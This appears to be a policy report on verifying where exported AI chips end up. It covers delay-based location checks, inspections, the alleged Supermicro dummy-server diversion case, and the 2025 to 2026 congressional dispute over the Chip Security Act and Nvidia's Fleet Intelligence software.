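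A missing reply also doesn't help BIS find the chip. A chip that smugglers keep offline in China and a chip that somebody has thrown away both fail to reply to a landmark server, so BIS can't tell them apart this way. Timing works well for confirming that honest customers still have their chips, which lets BIS concentrate on the others, but BIS needs other evidence to learn where the missing ones went.

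Slow replies raise a similar problem. If a chip replies so slowly that it could be anywhere on Earth, AI Frontiers suggests treating the delay as a warning sign. O'Gara and colleagues say regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted country whenever the timing can't rule that out. That rule would be hard on customers with poor connections, so investigating first would be fairer. IAPS also suggests looking for changes in reply time. If a chip that has always replied in 4 milliseconds starts taking 30, someone may have moved it, or the data centre may have changed its internet provider.

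### Tests on working GPUs

Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary version" of the method has worked on Nvidia's H100, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also refers to working H100 prototypes. Neither gives the distances, the number of trials or the error rate. The demonstration therefore shows that an existing chip can take part in such an exchange, but not how precisely timing can locate chips in the countries where smuggling is most common, or how well the method resists attempts to deceive it. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has since developed its own location software, which also times communication with its servers.

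The Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). At the speed of signals in fibre, this requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so a landmark server must be nearby.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports tests on rented GPUs that show how much the number and position of the servers matter. The researchers timed replies between cloud machines and internet measurement points at known places, then checked whether the results fitted the machine's claimed location and ruled out 11 other cities or sites.

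| Machine | Measurement points that gave a result | Tightest limit | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented GPU in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 169 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

In the Sofia test, the fastest reply took about 32 milliseconds. That ruled out New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik, about 4,000 km from Sofia. The B200 was close enough to a measurement point to reply in only 0.79 milliseconds, which makes the Action Fund's figure of 50 miles believable for some places. That result would be a poor guide to accuracy in a country with few servers.

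One of the 169 measurement points in the B200 test recorded a reply in under a millisecond from a great distance, which is impossible. The researchers attributed this to an error in the point's listed location and discarded the result. They could do so safely because the results from the other 168 points were consistent. With three or four landmark servers, it would have been much harder to tell which result was wrong.

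These tests timed replies from the computers containing the GPUs, not signed replies from the GPUs themselves, and nobody was trying to hide a machine. They provide good evidence about internet delays but little evidence about security.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by its manufacturing irregularities, much as a physical unclonable function does, rather than by a device key that someone might extract. The program makes different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. Tiny differences between chips affect the order in which the parts succeed, and a fresh challenge changes the conditions of the race, so an owner can't reuse an old answer. Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s and identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two.

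However, the fingerprint would be hard to combine with timing because each run took about 2.9 seconds. A 1 per cent variation would add 29 milliseconds of uncertainty, which corresponds to 2,900 km at fibre speed, more than the distance from Singapore to southern China. The maker would also have to record the correct answers before selling the chip. Daily checks for five years would use 1,825 challenges, and recording eight runs of each, as Tee and Happel did, would take about 12 hours per chip. They present the method as a proof of concept and still have to show that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or travels.

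### GPS, network mapping and inventory tools

IAPS puts the accuracy of GPS at about 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. But a GPS receiver calculates its position from faint satellite signals and then reports the result, so BIS would have to trust both the signals and the report. IAPS says faking the signals can cost as little as $200, and real signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre. DMG Mori can use GPS for its machine tools because its own employee takes the reading beside the machine.

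Some newer satellite services authenticate their signals, which O'Gara and colleagues think may make the signals harder to fake. Data centres would probably have to install antennas to use these services, and perhaps a secure clock near the chips.

Network mapping estimates a chip's location from network data, such as its internet address or nearby Wi-Fi and mobile transmitters. It can be accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in good conditions. However, these networks were not designed to prove location, and a chip would usually need an antenna to detect the transmitters. Network data may be more useful for checking estimates based on timing. In the Sofia test, the machine's internet provider was Bulgarian, which made Reykjavik unlikely even though the timing had not ruled it out.

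Companies also use inventory tools to track their own equipment. These tools help an honest operator find which rack a server is in, but they are less reliable for export enforcement because the company under investigation may control the records.

### Inspections in person, by post and by video

An inspector can visit a data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with BIS's records. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits highly but consider them too expensive for routine use, so they recommend checking a random sample. Sampling is much better at exposing large diversions than small ones. If a tenth of a customer's 2,400 chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 22 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 per cent are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 220 for the same chance.

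Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, when inspections need to be random or at very short notice. With more warning, a customer could prepare the site before the inspectors arrived.

Even good inspections can miss undeclared sites. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because its inspections concentrated on particular facilities. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. Similarly, an inspector who found every registered chip in a Malaysian data centre would not detect chips diverted before registration.

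BIS could also ask customers to send chips in. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, it would pick serial numbers at random and give the customer 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could lend the customer replacements. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so a few more removals should not disrupt them much. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but this is weaker proof than seeing the chip in its rack, because one could be flown in from China within hours. The receiving office would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number.

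Video is cheaper than a visit and less disruptive than removing a chip. Fixed cameras could watch the equipment continuously, or an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gave directions. The main worry is that AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest unpredictable requests, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack, and cameras that sign their footage with their own keys. Fixed cameras could also film each other, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on another. These precautions make deception harder but still don't let an auditor touch the equipment.

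### The staged servers in the Super Micro case

Physically checking the equipment matters because of what prosecutors say happened in South-East Asia. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against three people over servers diverted to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* identified them as a senior vice president who sat on the company's board, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor, and said the alleged conduct broke company policies.

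The indictment alleges that the defendants and others put the dummy servers in a customer's warehouses to convince compliance staff that the equipment had never left South-East Asia. Fortune (2026) puts the alleged number of dummies in the thousands. The Commerce Department visited in December 2025, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Before the visit, the contractor and another broker allegedly relabelled dummies and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. Avellar and Grunewald write that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

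To guard against this kind of deception, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the credentials of everyone present, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works. The strongest check they mention is to switch on a sample of chips and ask for attestation. A replica with no working GPU has no device key, so it can't produce a valid signature.

Timing checks could have shown that none of the servers had ever come online, which is odd for expensive equipment that loses value as newer chips appear. That alone might not have exposed the replicas, because genuine servers in a warehouse would also have been offline, but it would have given an inspector good reason to open the boxes and plug some of the servers in.

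### How two assessments compare the methods

Two reports from 2026 compare these methods and mostly agree on which are best. Avellar and Grunewald consider only methods that could be ready in about a year and rate the effectiveness of each as low, medium or high. In *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET assess whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay-based checks currently meet all four criteria.

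| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Delay-based location verification | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Mail-in inspection | High | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | Medium | Not secure enough |
| GPS | Not rated | Not secure enough |
| Network mapping | Not rated | Not secure enough |
| Inventory tools | Not rated | Not secure enough |
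| Export paperwork | Low | Not one of its five categories |

Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET most clearly over mail-in inspections, perhaps partly because they use different standards. Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if people can evade it, and they want to combine several. CSET recommends that BIS accept only methods that meet every criterion. CSET's approach seems better for deciding which single check an exporter may rely on, while Avellar and Grunewald's is more useful for deciding what else to do when that check finds a problem.

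Experts also differ on how soon timing could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would take about a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart had rated it highly feasible but estimated two to four. The H100 demonstration supports the shorter estimate for the chip software, but building a registry and agreeing on who runs the servers could take longer.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, calculating for each what inspections and delay-based checks would cost and how many diverted chips each method could be expected to detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. CSET therefore considers delay-based checks more cost-effective and inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up leads.

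Any such calculation depends on assumptions about how many chips smugglers have diverted, how many of those each method would detect and what each check costs. Suppose landmark servers cost $12.5 million a year and cover 200,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 20,000. If the checks flag half of the diverted chips, each one costs $1,250 to detect. If they flag only one in 20, the cost rises to $12,500, which is still well below the price of the chip. Doubling the number of chips would add little to the cost of the servers, but inspectors would have more sites to visit or more chips to check at each site.

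This difference makes CSET's result plausible, but the number of scenarios makes it look more certain than it is. Running 10 million combinations shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular set of figures. It can't correct an assumption that all the combinations share, and nobody yet has data from a large working system to check the scenarios against. Inspections might be expected to do well where a few very large data centres hold most of the chips, because one visit could cover thousands. Since they never came out ahead, either timing is far cheaper or the scenarios didn't include conditions favourable enough to inspectors.

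Feldgoise also told Tavenner that delay-based checks have serious limitations. They don't show who is using a chip, as Tech Policy Press points out, and they would raise false alarms. At the replacement rate in the study of A100s and H100s, ordinary hardware faults would stop about 900 of the example's 200,000 chips from responding each year. Unless owners reported each replacement to the registry, BIS would have to spend time and money distinguishing those 900 from smuggled chips.

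## The dispute over mandatory chip location checks, 2025 to 2026

Congress has been debating since May 2025 whether to make exporters check where their AI chips end up. The Chip Security Act, which would require this, had not become law by 5 December 2026, but leaders of both chambers had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Nvidia at first warned against built-in controls but later required some foreign customers to run its own location software.

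### The first bill and China's complaint

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, was among the House sponsors. Lawmakers said the necessary technology already existed, but Nvidia did not publicly confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips.

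On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to bypass a device's security) in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that any H20 contained either technology, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

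The United States had only just let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the chip, which helped Chinese chipmakers, so the complaint may have been as much about industrial policy as security. But the bill's call for trackers in future chips did give buyers good reason to ask about existing ones, and Nvidia had no easy way to prove that a chip contained no hidden function.

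### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia argued in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure in equipment that hospitals, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars depend on. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) also emphasised the warning about hackers.

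In the post, Nvidia mostly argued against a requirement that the Chip Security Act did not contain, and said little about checks that only report a chip's location. It rejected the comparison with phone features such as "find my phone", arguing that those are optional software under the user's control. It said it had always supported open software that ran with the user's "knowledge and consent". That position was consistent with a location service that customers chose to install, and Nvidia announced one four months later.

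### The trackers in the boxes

Just over a week after Nvidia's post, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some chip shipments. The trackers were usually in the packaging, but some were inside the servers.

The report did not support China's allegation, because the trackers were separate devices and nobody said that Nvidia had built anything into the H20. That distinction may not have reassured a foreign customer who found a tracker in a new server, since Nvidia could vouch for its chips but not for what American officials had added to the shipment.

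Hidden trackers can follow a chip in transit, when it is switched off and cannot send timed replies to a landmark server. But they work only until someone finds them or throws away the packaging, and resellers in China told Reuters that they already searched diverted shipments. Trackers therefore suit an investigation of a particular shipment better than routine checks on hundreds of thousands of chips.

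### Fleet Intelligence and the industry's opposition

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. A year later Jensen Huang was much more direct, telling senators that Nvidia had developed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

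In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By July, members of Congress were trying to add the act and two other chip measures to the defence bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

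Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's views in an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November. He said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, since he sponsored the bill and was recalling unrecorded conversations. It is believable mainly because of what Nvidia had already built. It can also be reconciled with the association's position. Nvidia's engineers may have meant that they could make a chip report its location, while the association may have doubted that the report would be reliable everywhere or when someone tried to falsify it.

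### A scandal and the defence bill

Support for the bill grew in November 2026, mostly for non-technical reasons. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, of ties to Chinese intelligence, and Jensen Huang had had a relationship with her. He told senators that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information and had not believed she was a Chinese agent. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limiting chip exports to China.

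On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that their records will be used in BIS audits. Nvidia also said that it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and apply the new remote-access rules worldwide. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia was seeking an outside candidate for the new post of chief compliance officer, who would report to both Huang and the board.

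Three days later Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. He said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

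Scott had removed the last known obstacle to the bill earlier that day. He had signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last one needed to attach three bills to the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The three were the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

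As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not published the final text, though Bloomberg reported that it could appear within days. They could still change the bill's wording, just as they had softened the MATCH Act's rules on servicing equipment.

Nvidia's position on mandatory location checks is unclear. It says it has "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities, and it supports putting the remote-access rules into law, but neither is an endorsement of mandatory checks. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now claimed to be in favour.

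### What the committee's text requires

Rehman quotes the main clauses of the March 2026 text. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The last two categories are needed because a rule covering only chips that leave the United States would miss much of the trade.

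The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. The committee listed about four options, including ping-based checks and periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination. Only one would be needed, and the Commerce Department would choose it. Newsroom America's summary of the draft also includes "company attestations", which are apparently assurances from a company, not statements that a chip signs with its device key.

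The bill is therefore less of a location mandate than either side tends to suggest. If Commerce chose timed replies, exporters would have to run something like the systems IAPS proposed in 2024. If it accepted company assurances, little would change, because smugglers already sign false paperwork. CSET's advice to accept only inspections and delay-based checks would matter most when officials write the rule.

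The bill's sponsors had originally wanted something stricter and faster.

| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Where the mechanism is | The chip must be "outfitted" with it | Can be an audit at the customer's site |

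The change in purpose is sensible, because timing is better at ruling out China than at finding a chip's exact location. The change also means honest customers have to reveal less. However, the new wording is less useful when someone has moved a chip to the wrong company in a permitted country.

The harm from the later deadline depends on how much smuggling the checks would prevent. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 averages about 19,000 a month. At that rate, about 117,000 more chips would be smuggled in another six months, though no check would have stopped all of them. Rehman assumes pressure from the industry association lengthened the deadlines and points out that they are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner.

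The 2025 bill also required anyone with an export licence to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been the target of tampering. This matters because a chipmaker's liability for a reseller's diversion depends on what the chipmaker knew. Even without the reporting duty, location software would make it harder for the company to claim ignorance, because its own server could hold a record of a chip responding from the wrong country.

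The bill states that it does not require a kill switch. That limits what Commerce could demand under it, but the bill cannot stop a later Congress from passing a different law.

### Security holes and infeasible rules

Nvidia's security objection is a strong argument against kill switches. If one command could disable thousands of GPUs, anyone who stole the means of issuing it could attack hospitals and data centres at the same time. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that a chip responding to a location check only signs a random number. This doesn't let the server that receives the response change what the chip is doing.

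Location software still adds some risk, because it is one more program that accepts messages over a network and could contain bugs. That risk is probably small for companies that already run Nvidia's drivers and firmware. The location records are a more serious worry, because a list of where the world's most powerful AI chips are would interest foreign intelligence services and thieves. BIS or Nvidia would have to protect that list for years. Inspections avoid the software risk but still produce the list.

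The claim that the mandates are infeasible has become harder to defend. When the industry association made it in March 2026, researchers had already reported a rudimentary location check working on H100s, and Nvidia had announced a tool that could show which country a chip was in. By the end of November, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The committee's text would also require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, and only "to the maximum extent practicable", so Commerce could not lawfully demand something impossible.

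The "untested" criticism is stronger. Customers who installed Fleet Intelligence voluntarily had no reason to deceive it, so a deployment of 100,000 chips is weak evidence of how the software would perform against smugglers. The feasibility clause also has a drawback, because companies could argue that timed replies were not yet "appropriate" on the relevant date and that Commerce should settle for audits or assurances, even if timing improved a year later.

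### Distrust among foreign buyers

China's summons of Nvidia is the best evidence that location checks could reduce American companies' sales. No law required a tracking function in the H20, and nobody had shown that it contained one, but a proposal in Congress was enough to give the regulator grounds for the summons. Customers elsewhere may also dislike a chip that reports to a server run by an American company for the benefit of the American government.

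But China is a poor guide to how other customers will react. Its government wants to replace American chips with domestic ones, so it has reason to encourage suspicion of the American ones. A cloud company in Malaysia has few alternatives to Nvidia and may prefer a location check to a refused licence. Reliable checks could even help such customers, because BIS would have less reason to treat every buyer in the region as a potential smuggler. Without such checks, whole countries can face restrictions, as the new licence requirement for five countries shows.

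Secrecy would make the distrust worse. Customers can read the documentation for a disclosed check, watch what the software sends and decide whether to buy, but they could do none of this with the hidden trackers. Nvidia's policy is disclosed, but the change was sudden. In August 2025 the company defended location features as long as they were optional, and 15 months later it required one for foreign neoclouds. Those customers know about the software, but their consent means less when they cannot get the chips without accepting it.

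### Privacy in rented data centres

A data-centre operator might not want anyone to know how many chips it has or where they are. Competitors could use the figures to work out its capacity, and a government could use them to estimate a rival country's computing power. The 2026 text partly addresses this concern by covering only illegal diversion. A well-designed system could confirm that a chip is in a permitted area without recording the exact building.

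Cloud customers have less to fear from a location check, because it does not show who is renting a chip or what they are computing. But operators also use Fleet Intelligence to monitor performance, so how much customers reveal depends on which of its data Nvidia receives and which Nvidia passes to BIS.

The remote-access rule threatens cloud customers' privacy more than location checks do, because someone has to find out which customers are Chinese companies. Removing location checks from the defence bill would not remove this need.

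### Licences to run a chip

Critics of tracing schemes often warn that officials will expand them. European police used printer tracking dots, a system meant to combat forged banknotes, to trace other documents. One of the bill's own sponsors has described the next step beyond location checks for AI chips.

In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to keep them from starting up without a proper export licence. The startup rule would address the main weakness of a location check, which is that it cannot recover a missing chip or stop anyone from using it. A smuggled chip without a licence would be useless for computing, so fewer people would pay $50,000 for one.

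The plan would also bring back the objections that the Chip Security Act mostly avoids. How serious they are depends on whether the licence expires. If a chip needed permission only once, the issuer's power would end when the customer switched it on, and a smuggler could move it afterwards. If the licence needed renewing, say every 90 days, a smuggled chip would eventually stop working, but so would an honest customer's chip if the issuer went bankrupt, lost its records or fell out with the customer's government. The issuer could also disable a chip by declining to renew its licence, without sending a shutdown command.

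Owners of Japanese machine tools already face a similar restriction, since a machine that locks after a move needs a code from its maker. An unrenewed licence could be more disruptive than a locked milling machine, because it could stop a data centre that serves thousands of companies instead of a single workshop.

Foster's plan shows that the worry about expansion is realistic, but not that location checks make expansion inevitable. Nvidia's GPUs already have device keys and can prove their identity, so much of the groundwork for operating licences exists whether or not Congress passes the bill. Under the disclaimer on kill switches, supporters of licences would at least have to win a separate vote.

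### Who stands to gain

Nvidia has a financial interest in weak controls. Every smuggled chip was first sold to someone, so effective enforcement could reduce sales to resellers as well as to China. Faisal reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, though it has told investors to expect no revenue there.

Nvidia also has an interest in running the checks itself. Fleet Intelligence could satisfy officials without giving a competitor or a government agency direct access to the equipment of Nvidia's customers. It would also make those customers more dependent on Nvidia's software.

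The Megaspeed case shows the risk of relying on a seller to assess evidence that its chips were diverted. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspections of the company's data centres. Huang told senators that staff there had seemed reluctant to let inspectors look in some of the boxes. Yet he testified in December 2026 that he still believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, despite the gap between the number of chips it imported and the number Nvidia found. He may be right, but a company that had not made the sale could judge the evidence more easily.

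The new requirement also covers only part of the market. A cloud company like Megaspeed would have to install Fleet Intelligence, but a shell company that buys a few servers from a reseller and disappears is not a neocloud and has no reason to install it. The tool now covers 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

Firms that sell tracking have the opposite incentive to chipmakers. Lucid Computing, a start-up developing location verification for AI chips, would gain customers if Commerce required timed replies but would gain little if it chose audits. Such firms know the technology well, but their estimates of its accuracy and cost deserve the same caution as the industry association's doubts.

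### How well the Clipper comparison fits

Nvidia's blog post said the Clipper chip represented "everything wrong with built-in backdoors". The comparison is more convincing for some proposals than for others.

| | Clipper | Delay-based location check | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secrets? | Two government agencies held the parts of every chip's key | Each chip holds its own device key | Whoever can issue the shutdown command |
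| What do outsiders learn? | What people said on the phone | Which chip replied and roughly where it is | Nothing, unless it also reports back |
| Can an outsider control the device? | No | No | Yes |

The central store of keys was one of Clipper's worst features, and a location check doesn't need one. Nvidia does hold the key it uses to certify its chips, and anyone who stole it could make a fake device look genuine. Nvidia already needs this key for attestation, so location checks would not create that risk, but they would give smugglers a new reason to want the key.

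A location check also reveals much less than Clipper did. It shows BIS where a chip is, which the exporter has usually already had to state on a form, so for an honest customer it confirms the paperwork.

Clipper, like a kill switch, concentrated power over many devices in a few hands, and Nvidia is right that this makes an attractive target. But the Clipper comparison does not fit even kill switches very well, because officials could listen to calls on a Clipper phone but could not turn the phone off remotely.

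Nvidia's account of Clipper's technical failure is misleading. Nvidia says researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. The flaw that Matt Blaze found weakened police access to calls, not their privacy. A similar flaw in a location check would let a smuggler send BIS a false answer. That would be a good reason to doubt the check's value, but it would not put other customers at risk.

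The post is more convincing when it says that Clipper undermined users' confidence. Some foreign buyers will distrust a chip that responds to an American server for much the same reason. Foster's operating licences would fit the comparison even better. Like Clipper's escrow agents, the issuer would hold a secret that a great many chips depended on, and it would also have a power over those chips that Clipper never gave anyone.
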